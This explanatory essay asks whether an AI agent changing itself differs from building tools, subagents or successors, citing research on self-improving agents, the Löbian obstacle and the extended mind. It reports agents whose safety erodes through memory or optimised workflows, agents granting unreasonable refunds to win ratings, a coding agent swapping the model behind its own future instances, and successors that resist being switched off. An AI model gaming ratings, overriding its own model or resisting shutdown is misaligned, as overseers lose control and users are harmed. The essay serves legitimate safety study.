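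Changes to an agent's scaffold or its weights can make it better at training models. *TrainExplorer* used GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in the standard Claude Code scaffold. Adding specialised agents for planning, building and criticism, along with a library of more than 300 research papers, raised the score by 7.3 points with no change to the model's weights. The gain came partly from trying more approaches, as TrainExplorer switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code.

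Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, changed the weights instead. They collected 324 successful sessions in which strong models had trained other models, and trained two smaller models on them. The larger, with 35 billion parameters, improved its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 29.95, about level with GLM-5.2 under the same conditions. The smaller model's score rose from 7.7 to 16.5.

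Both of the smaller models already had a scaffold with written guidance on how to train a model. Even so, the smaller of the two completed a working training job in only 10 of the 28 settings before the teaching, compared with 24 afterwards. This fits what happened to GPT-5 nano. A good scaffold can help a competent model a fair amount, but it helps much less if the model can't carry out the steps.

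Gao and colleagues note that they haven't yet used one of their models to train an improved successor to itself. Their agents, like all of those on PostTrainBench, train models much smaller than the strongest ones in use. This wouldn't be an obstacle for a sorting agent that needs a small specialist model, but it would matter for an agent trying to build a model as capable as itself.

### What the laboratories report

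AI companies are working on that larger version of the problem with people still involved. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic describes this as superhuman performance at a goal that someone else has set.

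Later reports suggest that this is already speeding up the building of successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. According to *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026), most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much less confidence.

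*Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI might soon speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in its own policy. OpenAI gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement the same month, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), which also cautions that most of the evidence in this area comes from the laboratories themselves. Google DeepMind credits recent progress in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement. Its agents already control part of the computing power that goes into the next versions, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

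None of this converts easily into a share like the one SIA provides, because a whole company of people and models is building a new set of weights. People also remain closely involved in most of the work. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human interaction.

### Changes in conduct while the weights stay fixed

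These results all concern ability. An agent's weights also carry much of its safety training, such as its habit of refusing harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that training still holds when agents leave their weights unchanged and improve themselves through memory, tools and workflow, meaning the order in which an agent or a group of agents carries out its steps.

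One experiment tested memory with a coding agent that ran on the open model Qwen3-Coder. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary, harmless bug-fixing problems and wrote down strategies that had helped, with no change to its weights. Before this, it had refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the proportion of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

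Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the feedback each action had received. The models often copied whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was plainly wrong for the case at hand. In one example, a medical agent reassured a patient who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of the cases. Without any memory, none of them did so. The cases were written to elicit this behavior, so the rate in everyday use would presumably be lower, but the comparison with no memory is strong evidence that the records caused it.

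The shift can be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed because it had started giving refunds to get good ratings.

Workflow changes had a similar effect through a different mechanism. An automatic system spent 20 rounds optimizing a model's coding workflow solely for correct answers. The resulting workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts, then combined them into one answer. But refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous one when the request was for malicious software.

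Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive of files. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive whose file paths pointed into the operating system's own folders. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs on average. In about half of the failures the tool itself was flawed, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. There is no matching figure for agents that did the second task without having built anything, so the results show that homemade tools are risky but not whether making them changes how an agent behaves.

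Agents were even worse at judging tools made by others. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools, the most cautious model refused 7.3% of the time.

Safety also declined when models changed their weights. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had trained themselves on tasks of their own making, and safety declined gradually in all of them, even when the training data contained nothing harmful. So the evidence doesn't favour either building or self-modification on safety, and an agent whose weights never change can still stop behaving as its makers intended.

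Simple fixes helped a little. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide each case for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the last step of the optimised workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. Both systems still refused far less often than they had at the start.

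## How do the results of building and of self-modification differ?

Even a perfect relay has a different result from an edit. An edit leaves the office with one sorter that has new code, while a relay leaves it with the old sorter and a program on the disk. More computing power or better engineering could eliminate some of the differences that follow, but others would remain however good the engineering became.

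### Two agents instead of one

If the file-sorting agent rewrites itself, the new version replaces the old one, and switching off the new version ends the sorting. If it starts a subagent instead, either one can keep working after the other is switched off. This is a difference in kind, but it lasts only while both are running. Once an agent that built a successor has stopped, only the successor is left, much as only the new version is left after self-modification. Even a script on a timer can keep moving files after the agent that wrote it has shut down.

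Two agents can also come into conflict. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, imagines a paper clip AI that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the paper clip AI's hardware, and it destroys the paper clip AI when the latter tries to disable it. Giving both systems the same goal may not help, because if each gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the first AI has built a more capable competitor.

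However, a builder that is still running can be useful. The sorter could test its replacement on last month's files and delete it if it did worse. After an edit, only the edited agent remains to judge the change. When Salib, a law professor, posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, one reader suggested that an AI could improve itself in small steps and return to a backup if its values got worse. Salib answered that the changed AI would not want to go back, because it would want to keep its new goals. The people in charge could still restore the backup. But an agent working alone has an independent check only if its old version keeps running, and that helps only while the old version is strong enough to act on what it finds.

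### Getting the goals across

An agent that edits one part of itself can leave the rest unchanged, including its goals, but an agent that builds a new agent has to give it goals, which Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of value loading.

They give two reasons why value loading is hard. The builder may not know exactly what it wants, and optimization magnifies small gaps between the goal it wrote down and the goal it had in mind, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the sorter can't spell out what makes a category correct, so it tells its successor to minimize the number of files that people send back. A mediocre successor would do this by sorting files correctly. A much stronger one might discover that nobody ever sends back a file from the archive folder, and put everything there. Demski and Garrabrant call this the extremal form of the law, in which the written goal matches the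 real one across the ordinary range of behavior but not outside it. A weak successor might show no sign of the problem, so testing one first could be misleading.

A milder form affects anyone who builds several candidates and keeps the one with the best test score. Part of a top score is usually luck, so the chosen candidate tends to do worse afterwards than its score suggested.

MIRI mentions avoiding value loading by making the original agent more capable while keeping its values. In a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, many copies of a small agent work in a large tree, each splitting its problem into parts for the copies below. Nobody has to write the goals down, because every copy already has them. However, the small agent must be able to split problems without setting off harmful searches further down the tree.

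But a tree of copies is a group of subagents, so it is external construction. The sorter could likewise copy its own weights file and improve the copy. So whether an agent starts from something that already has its goals matters more than whether it edits itself or builds something else.

Self-modification doesn't reliably preserve goals either. Salib's main reason is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training. In an experiment he describes, an AI earned reward for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. An AI that retrains itself runs the same risk as one that trains a successor. The paper clip AI may have learned to value bending metal, and more training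 could turn it into a system that values casting clips in molds. The new system would make more clips, but the old one would regard the new one as a failure.

Value loading therefore takes little effort in small edits and exact copies, but goals carry over much less reliably in anything that goes through a lot of new training.

### Trusting whatever acts next

Even with the right goals, the agent must decide whether to let the new version act on its own judgment. Fallenstein and Soares study this problem with a cautious agent that has a default action, such as passing a file to a human clerk. A clever but not fully trusted component suggests alternatives, each with a formal proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only true statements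 can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the agent with a new version of the same design. The new version will act on whatever it proves, so to approve it the agent needs the principle "if the new version proves a statement, that statement is true". If both versions use the same proof system, the agent can't establish this principle, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □*P* standing for "*P* is provable", the theorem is:

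□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

If a proof system can prove that its own proof of *P* would guarantee that *P* is true, then it can already prove *P*. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) points out, a proof system therefore can't prove that it is reliable about a statement it can't already prove.

Adding the principle as an extra axiom doesn't work either. Let *P* be the statement 0 = 1. The system can now prove that if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1. Since it can also prove that 0 is not 1, it can prove that 0 = 1 is not provable, and therefore that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system of this strength can do that only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent would approve any suggestion, including one to delete all the files.

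An agent that acts only on what it can prove can't justify even an obviously safe replacement that uses the same proof system, unless it assumes that whatever the system proves is true. Adding that assumption to the system lets the agent justify anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

The obstacle affects both building and self-modification. Weaver (2013) shows this in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* with a machine that may act only after it has proved a certain statement. Suppose the office lets the sorter shred a file only after proving that the legal period for keeping it has ended. The sorter builds an assistant that looks for such proofs in the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has found one. The sorter now knows that a proof exists, but it can't conclude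 from this that the period has ended. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

In Weaver's second case, which involves no assistant, the machine finds a short argument that a proof exists, but the proof itself is astronomically long, so the machine can't act on its conclusion. A programmer could solve both cases by telling the machine to accept "this is provable" as sufficient. But Weaver shows that the machine can still get stuck if it proves only that the statement is either true or provable.

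Trusting too easily causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares imagine an agent whose goal is that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. It reasons that if it waits, then a moment later it will either press the button or have a good argument that the press will still happen. It concludes that the goal will be met either way, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button. The paradox requires only enough trust in whoever decides next, so a chain of successors can fall into it as easily as a single agent. For example, the sorter leaves an urgent file for the successor it will build tonight, and that successor leaves it for the next one. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory avoids the paradox because the Löbian obstacle prevents it from proving that waiting is safe, so it presses the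 button.

The known solutions are partial, and they apply equally to self-modification and to building successors. In the simplest, each generation uses a weaker proof system, which the previous generation can prove sound. An agent that starts seven levels above the weakest system can justify only seven rewrites or seven generations of successors. A more promising construction allows an endless sequence, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before a given time".

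Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, which probably describes language models better than formal proof does. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one system of this kind ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Demski and colleagues also use probabilities in their proofs that certain agents never prefer to modify themselves, but they admit that in one of these proofs the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They define an agent as trusting another if it wouldn't choose to modify that agent when given the chance, whether the other agent is its own later self or a separate system. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

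A simple tool avoids these problems if the agent can check the tool's answers. Weaver's machine is permitted to act once it has checked the assistant's proof, without having to establish that the assistant is reliable, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. But checking whether a file belongs under embezzlement may take as much reading as sorting it, and a relay is of little use if the sorter repeats all the work.

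The sorter could instead check the tool once and rely on it from then on. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on such checks in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider any automatic test, or gate, that always either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Their model treats both the agent and the update as programs, so the result covers edited agents and separate successors.

Their proof constructs a program that computes the gate's decision about it, then gives a bad answer if the gate accepts it and a good one if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, so no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. A gate can still be safe if it also rejects some improvements. It can also work perfectly if it scores a limited number of proposals on runs of limited length, since it can try them all. The guarantee then covers only that limited score, and Moser and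 colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one.

A short script with a time limit can fit within such bounds, but a successor that will face unforeseen files can't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that building a stronger system to do the checking doesn't help, because that system would need checking too. Trust differs in kind between tools whose answers can be checked and anything that acts unsupervised, whether that is a newly built system or the agent's own edited self.

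### Speed and running cost

A relay has to pass information between the agent and the program, usually as text if the agent runs on a language model. If a subagent reads 50,000 words and sends back a 500-word summary, the summary may leave out something the sorter needs. An edited sorter avoids this bottleneck and the time it takes to pass messages.

But building can also be faster. A script can classify thousands of files while a language model is still reading the first few. The sorter can also start twenty subagents at once, whereas editing itself would still leave only one sorter. In the tests by Xia and colleagues, toolmaking slightly lowered GPT-5's average cost per problem. These are all differences in speed or expense, and either method can do better. Faster machines alone might not remove the limit that SIA reached with scaffold changes, though a better builder might have raised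 it.

### Reading, logging and deleting

People can read a script, log every run and delete it. A change to a model's weights is much harder to interpret. Salib wrote in 2024 that a trained system's goals are spread across billions of numbers and that nobody knew how to determine what subgoals it had.

Much of the difference in how easy the results are to read comes from what the agent produces, whether it builds something new or modifies itself. A successor that is a neural network is as hard to read as an edited model, because both are files full of numbers. A few lines of ordinary code are equally readable in the agent's own program or in a separate file.

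People may be able to read code without understanding it. The optimized workflow that made a model less safe in Shao and colleagues' experiments looked harmless. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether the program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. People can still understand many short programs.

Changes to the weights are easier to detect than scripts but harder to understand. The office knows where the weights file is and can compare it with a stored fingerprint every night. The comparison reveals any change but doesn't explain it, and restoring yesterday's file undoes the change. A script is easy to understand but may be hard to find, because it could be in a temporary folder, inside another program or on a rented server, with copies elsewhere.

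Some things an agent might build are hard to hide. Salib points out that an AI that wanted faster hardware might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a good chance of noticing. How much effort it takes to inspect the result therefore depends on what the agent makes and where it runs.

### Would an agent want a successor?

People usually assume that an AI would want a more capable version of itself to exist, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

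Salib argues that many AIs would have good reason not to. The standard case for fearing powerful AI rests on three premises: a highly intelligent system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to gather resources and protect itself, and giving it exactly the right goal is hard. Salib's point is that an AI considering whether to create a stronger AI faces the same danger as a human. (He says that his talk of AIs fearing and wanting things can be read as metaphor, since the argument needs only that they act as if they did.)

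Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and passing its goals on to the improved version. Salib expects them to come in that order, because ordinary moviegoers can understand the danger, few people can advance AI research, and nobody has solved the problem of passing on goals. He predicts that AI progress will level off temporarily at around human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide.

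This argument applies equally to building a successor and to self-modification. Salib sets aside whether the new system would be the same agent, because what matters to the old system is whether its goals survive.

Readers on the Alignment Forum replied that a digital mind could improve more safely by attaching a calculator or a search engine to itself, making copies that delete themselves after one task, or training narrow AIs "to act as fingers". Most of these are tools and subagents. Salib agreed that some upgrades are less risky but thought they were less likely to transform what an AI can do. SIA's results support him on the graphics-processor task but not on the other two, where scaffold changes brought most of the improvement. So even if Salib is right, a wary agent might still improve by building tools instead of successors.

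Today's agents show little sign of this wariness. In Irregular's experiments, a coding agent replaced the model behind its own future instances during routine maintenance. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about systems that understand and pursue their own goals. He excludes tool-like AIs that people use to improve AI, though he considers them a serious danger.

An agent may also have goals that refer to itself. Salib thinks such goals are likely to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. An AI trained to make paper clips may learn to maximize the metal that *it* bends. If it cared only about the total metal bent, a faithful successor would be as good as its own future self, and Salib allows that it might gladly accept replacement. With the self-referring goal, even an exact copy is a competitor, because the metal the copy bends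 doesn't count toward its goal.

This is a difference in kind, and it gives such an agent a reason to prefer self-modification to building a successor, if it regards the edited version as itself. It has no similar reason to avoid tools, because an agent that bends metal with a tool has still bent the metal itself. In a relay, the agent would still take every action itself, even though the outside program made all the choices.

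## Is there a principled line between changing oneself and building something else?

An agent that cares only about what *it* does, like Salib's imagined paper clip AI, has to be able to tell itself apart from everything else. So does anyone who wants to forbid an agent to change itself. The document sorter supplies six cases on which to try the distinction:

- a throwaway script, which the sorter writes to turn one batch of scanned files into text, runs once and deletes;
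- a kept script, which checks files against the list of legally decisive facts;
- a notes file about past mistakes, which the sorter reads every time it starts;
- a subagent, which the sorter starts by giving a prompt to a second copy of its own model;
- a small trained model, to which the sorter sends all files about theft and embezzlement;
- a successor, which takes over the inbox.

Most people would probably say that the sorter changes itself when it writes notes and builds something else when it creates a successor. A principled line would explain both answers and settle the four cases in between. Each of six promising tests fails on one of those cases, because its result depends on a detail that doesn't affect where the files end up.

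### Where the thing is

Under the strictest definition, an agent changes itself only by changing its weights, so none of the six cases would count, not even the notes. But notes and weights are less separate than they seem.

A language model passes a text through a stack of layers. For each word, a layer gathers information from the earlier words and then multiplies the result by matrices of weights. *Learning without training* (2025) showed that, in a single layer of a basic design, the earlier text has exactly the effect that a certain change to the weights would have had. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved the same for whole models of the kinds now in use. Let *z* be the list of numbers that reaches a weight matrix *W* when the notes are absent, and *z*<sub>C</sub> the list that reaches it when they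 are present. The change is

Δ*W* = *W*(*z*<sub>C</sub> − *z*)*z*ᵀ / ‖*z*‖²

Suppose *W* is the single row (2, 3), *z* is (1, 0) and *z*<sub>C</sub> is (1, 1). The layer computes 2 + 3 = 5 with the notes and 2 without them. The formula adds 3 to the first entry of *W*, so the new row (5, 3) gives 5 without the notes. A second correction, to the numbers that scale the layer's output, makes up the rest of the difference.

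Goldwaser and colleagues edited the weights of a small Google model to replace a prompt that asked for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. Without the prompt, the edited model chose the same words as the original did with it, as long as the arithmetic was precise enough.

Whatever a note does to the sorter's next word, some edit to its weights would have done too, so a line between the two can't rest on how they affect a single decision. A note still isn't a weight edit. Each matching edit is right for only one next word, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute it at every step, and no such edit happens when a model simply reads a note. The proof also shows only that weight edits can match notes, so some weight edits may have effects that no note could match.

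The looser reading counts the scaffold as part of the agent, which brings in the notes but leaves it unclear where the scaffold ends. Xia and colleagues write that Live-SWE-agent, the coding agent that writes its own scripts, evolves "its own scaffold", but also that the method "leaves the underlying scaffold unchanged". These statements can both be true if "scaffold" includes the scripts in the first and means only the control program in the second. They define a tool as a script that can run in the agent's environment, and the script for reading library records was in the computer's temporary folder.

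This test fails on the kept script. Under this test, the sorter has changed itself if it saves the script in its own tools folder, but has built something else if it saves the script on the office's shared drive, even though the same checks run either way.

### Whether it changes later decisions

Perhaps an agent changes itself when it does something that alters its own later decisions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, gives a way to measure this by comparing how likely the agent is to take each action in the same situation before and after the change. Half the sum of the absolute differences, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 for no change to 1 for completely different behavior. If the sorter would have filed a doubtful case as theft with 70% probability and as embezzlement with 30%, and a new note shifts these to 20%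 and 80%, the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

This test fails for the trained model because the result depends on how the sorter uses the model, even though the files end up in the same folders either way. If the sorter asks the small model about each theft file and copies its answer, the sorter's own decisions have changed. If it instead sets up an inbox rule that sends those files straight to the small model, the sorter makes no decisions about them, so there is nothing to compare.

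### Whether it lasts

Researchers who study agents that improve themselves usually also require that a change last, but they disagree about how long. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require a lasting effect on the agent's policy, which excludes the temporary effect of following an instruction. In *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) set the stricter requirement that a later run load the change. Zhou and colleagues require only that the change be reused later in the same task.

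Live-SWE-agent's scripts serve only the bug at hand. Zhou and colleagues use them as a leading example of an agent changing its own tools, but the scripts would not qualify under Wei and colleagues' rule. Wei and colleagues also exclude adding entries to a log under fixed rules, but they count learning a reusable procedure. The sorter's notes would therefore count only if they did more than record events.

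Throwaway scripts make it hard to draw the line at changes that last. Suppose the sorter writes the same checking script every morning, because its ordinary instructions lead it to, and deletes it every evening. Nothing it makes lasts overnight, so by this test it never changes itself, yet it sorts exactly like a sorter that keeps the script. Lasting also can't be the whole test, because a successor lasts, and so does every file the sorter has put in a folder, without being a change to the sorter.

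### Whether it is equipment or finished work

Zhou and colleagues need to distinguish an agent that improves itself from one that is simply good at its job. This is awkward for coding agents, which are made of code and also produce it. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify code by its purpose. They describe an agent by its assets (memory, skills, tools and the information it works from), its architecture and its weights, and treat anything it produces for a customer as separate. On this view, an agent changes itself when it writes a search tool for its own later use, but not when it repairs a customer's program.

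This is the best of the six tests. It explains why sorting a file isn't self-modification even though the file stays sorted, and its result doesn't depend on which folder a file is in. It also counts more as part of the agent than one might expect. How several agents divide their work is part of the architecture, so starting a subagent can be self-modification. Wei and colleagues likewise list delegation to subagents among the functions of the scaffold. Of the 108 methods in the survey, only 14 mainly change the weights.

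But one thing can be both equipment and product. Libra, a system covered in the survey, writes catalogs into a software project to help a model navigate it, and rewrites them when the model gets lost. The catalogs belong to the project, and later models can use them too. Similarly, if the clerks start running the sorter's kept script, it becomes a service to the office as well as the sorter's equipment, even though the script itself hasn't changed.

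The survey's definition is also a poor basis for a safety rule because a change counts as self-evolution only if it makes the agent better at later coding work. That suits a survey of improvement, but the definition would exclude an agent that edited itself and became careless or dangerous without becoming more capable.

### Whether it has goals

Perhaps an agent extends itself when it makes a tool, but builds something else when it makes a thing with goals, such as a subagent or successor. This distinction has some appeal, because people worry more about a new agent on their office computers than about a new script.

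The test fails on the trained model, which can be a tool or a subagent depending on a few lines of control code. The theft files go to the same places either way. The test also oddly treats the subagent as separate from the sorter, even though the subagent has the sorter's own weights and received its goal from the sorter a moment ago.

### Who controls it

An agent might consist of whatever it controls, much as people can move their own arms at will but not anyone else's. On this view, the sorter's scripts, notes and small model would be part of it because it can edit or delete them, while a successor that has taken over would be something else because the sorter no longer controls it.

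This test fails for the subagent. While the sorter runs, it can stop the subagent at any time, so by this test the subagent is part of the sorter. If the sorter shuts down and leaves the subagent running, the subagent becomes separate, even though its code, its prompt and what it does with the files haven't changed. The test has a worse problem outside the six cases. An office that forbids the sorter to edit its weights has taken control of them, so they would no longer be part of the sorter.

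In the table, "yes" means that by that test the sorter is changing itself.

| | In the sorter's own files? | Alters its later decisions? | Lasts? | Equipment for the sorter? | Without goals of its own? | Under the sorter's control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script | No | Yes, for one batch | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kept script | Depends on the folder | Yes | Yes | Yes, but clerks may use it too | Yes | Yes |
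| Notes file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent | Only a saved prompt | Yes | Only a saved prompt | Yes | No | While the sorter runs |
| Trained model | No | Depends on the routing | Yes | Yes | Depends on its use | Yes |
| Successor | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Case that breaks the test** | Kept script | Trained model | Throwaway script | Kept script | Trained model | Subagent |
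| **How to check** | Compare files with earlier copies | Run the sorter with and without it | List what remains after a run | Find out who uses it | Judge its behavior | Look up the permissions |

The notes get a yes on every test, and the successor gets a no on all but one. So the tests mostly agree with the ordinary view of these two extremes, but they disagree with one another about the cases in between.

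### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this question, which is where the mind stops and the rest of the world begins. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that if something outside the head does a job that everyone would call thinking if it were done inside, then it is part of the person's thinking. This is now known as the parity principle.

One of Clark and Chalmers' examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape in one's head takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button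 differently.

Their best-known example is about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and goes to 53rd Street too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she remembered. Somebody might take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon might also tamper with Inga's brain. A twin of Otto with an identical brain but the wrong address in his notebook would go to 51st Street.

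Clark and Chalmers apply this only to some of the things a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily access it, and automatically trusts its contents. He also endorsed each entry when he wrote it, though they are less sure this is necessary. They accept that the self then extends too, so that Otto is partly made of his notebook. Other people can also qualify. For example, a waiter might hold a customer's beliefs about their favorite meals.

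For the sorter, this means that writing notes is self-modification in the full sense. So is writing the kept script, provided the sorter runs it on every relevant file and accepts the answer. The trained model and the subagent can qualify under the same conditions. The successor can't, since the sorter is no longer there to consult it. Many of the cases the six tests failed on now have an answer, but that answer depends on how the sorter treats what it built, which can vary from one file to the next.

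Experiments with AI agents support this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models and their scaffolds to Otto and his notebook. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, treat Otto's conditions as measurable. They gave a program a fixed time budget for checking, before each action, whether it had already done the same thing. When the memory was in the same process and answered almost instantly, none of 12 actions was a repeat. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, no check fit into the budget, and an average of 7.2 of 12 actions were repeats. They argue that a fast memory can be part of the agent, while a slow one is something the agent consults. Speed isn't enough, though, because in another of their tests the agents saved up to 17 items to a very fast memory but read it only once per run.

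*The Library Theorem* (2026) goes further and argues that a model with a well-indexed set of files is a different thinking system, rather than the old model with a tool, as long as it uses the files. In its experiments, models looked up entries in such an index. They were right every time with 200 entries of plain numbers, but only 27% of the time with 200 encyclopedia entries, because they often answered from memory instead of opening the files. By the paper's own standard, the index would be part of the agent when it held numbers but not when it held encyclopedia entries.

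A test that looks only at what a thing does for the agent can also classify too much as self-modification. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple agents to find a goal on a grid. An agent that could see the shortest path and had only 16 adjustable weights for each action did better than one with 64 and no path, so the path served as memory. In another experiment, the path appeared as the agent moved around. Martin and colleagues found that agents can come to rely on such trails without intending to leave them. If anything that takes over the work of an agent's memory is part of the agent, then leaving a trail by walking is self-modification. A rule against self-modification in this sense would forbid nearly all the sorter's work, since each file it puts in a folder may influence what it does with the next.

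### The pencil that thinks

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole approach rests on a mistake, because a close connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other. They open with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. A nerve is tightly connected to the muscle it drives, but it isn't part of that muscle. Likewise, however much Otto relies on his notebook, it may simply be something he uses.

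Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process a thinking process. They propose that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed that they do. They also argue that brains process information in a limited number of distinctive ways, whereas a tool can be made of anything and work on any principle. They accept that minds could extend into the world in principle, as Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, but they think this doesn't happen.

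Clark replied that he had never claimed a notebook could think. A single brain cell can't think either, but it is still part of a thinking system. He and Chalmers had tried to explain when something becomes part of a larger system instead of something the system merely uses. He added that a theory of thinking wouldn't settle this. Even if everyone agreed on which kinds of thing can be part of a mind, something would still have to determine whose mind a given part belongs to, and he couldn't see what that could be except some form of connection.

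For software agents, Clark's reply is hard to answer. The weights are the closest counterpart to the brain, and a neural network processes information differently from ordinary code. But that difference can't separate the sorter from the subagent, the trained model and the successor, because all four run on neural networks. Counting only the weights as the agent would also exclude its control loop, which it needs in order to act.

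Adams and Aizawa are still right that heavy use doesn't prove that a thing is part of its user. If an office bans self-modification and then finds that its AI sorter relies on a script, the reliance alone doesn't show that the sorter has broken the rule.

### No line, a vague line or a conventional one

One response is that there is no line. Orseau and Ring's equation supports this view because it scores an agent without needing one. The failure of the six tests also supports it but doesn't prove it, since a seventh test or a combination of two might work.

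Changing oneself and building something else can still be different even if some cases between them can't be classified. Suppose the sorter's program has a hundred parts, and the sorter moves them one at a time into a separate program that it calls. After one move, almost anyone would say that it has edited itself. After a hundred, all that is left of the sorter is a stub that forwards files to something else. No single move turned editing into building, but the two differ, just as day and night differ although nobody can name the second when night begins. Clark and Chalmers take this view of their own puzzle cases. Otto's notebook can be a clear case of an object that holds a person's beliefs, even though there may be no definite answer for a rarely used address book.

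Zhou and colleagues describe something similar for AI agents, but as a matter of degree rather than a boundary. Changes to notes and tools are usually shallow, changes to control code go deeper, and changes to weights go deepest. The deeper the change, the more decisions it can affect and the harder it is to trace or undo.

A vague line is therefore a real one, but it makes a poor rule. Vague words work in law partly because a court can settle disputed cases later, and partly because most people aren't trying to find the limits. An agent told to sort files as well as possible will often choose something that falls among the unclear cases, even with no wish to cheat, because the useful options are there. A ban on self-modification would also get the clear cases wrong. It would forbid a notes file, the clearest example of self-modification, which few offices would want to forbid, and it would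 miss a successor, the clearest example of building something else, which any office would want to know about.

The remaining option is to draw a line by convention. Many countries let people vote from the day they turn 18, even though their judgment doesn't change that day, because a date of birth is easy to check and a test of maturity would be slow and easy to abuse. Such a line needs only to be easy to check and close enough to what people care about. AI researchers already work this way. Several of the systems that Wei and colleagues review let an agent edit only certain named parts of its scaffold. In their own framework, an agent may revise its internal checks but not the final scoring of its work. In theoretical work, *Corrigibility Transformation* uses a provisional definition of creating an agent.

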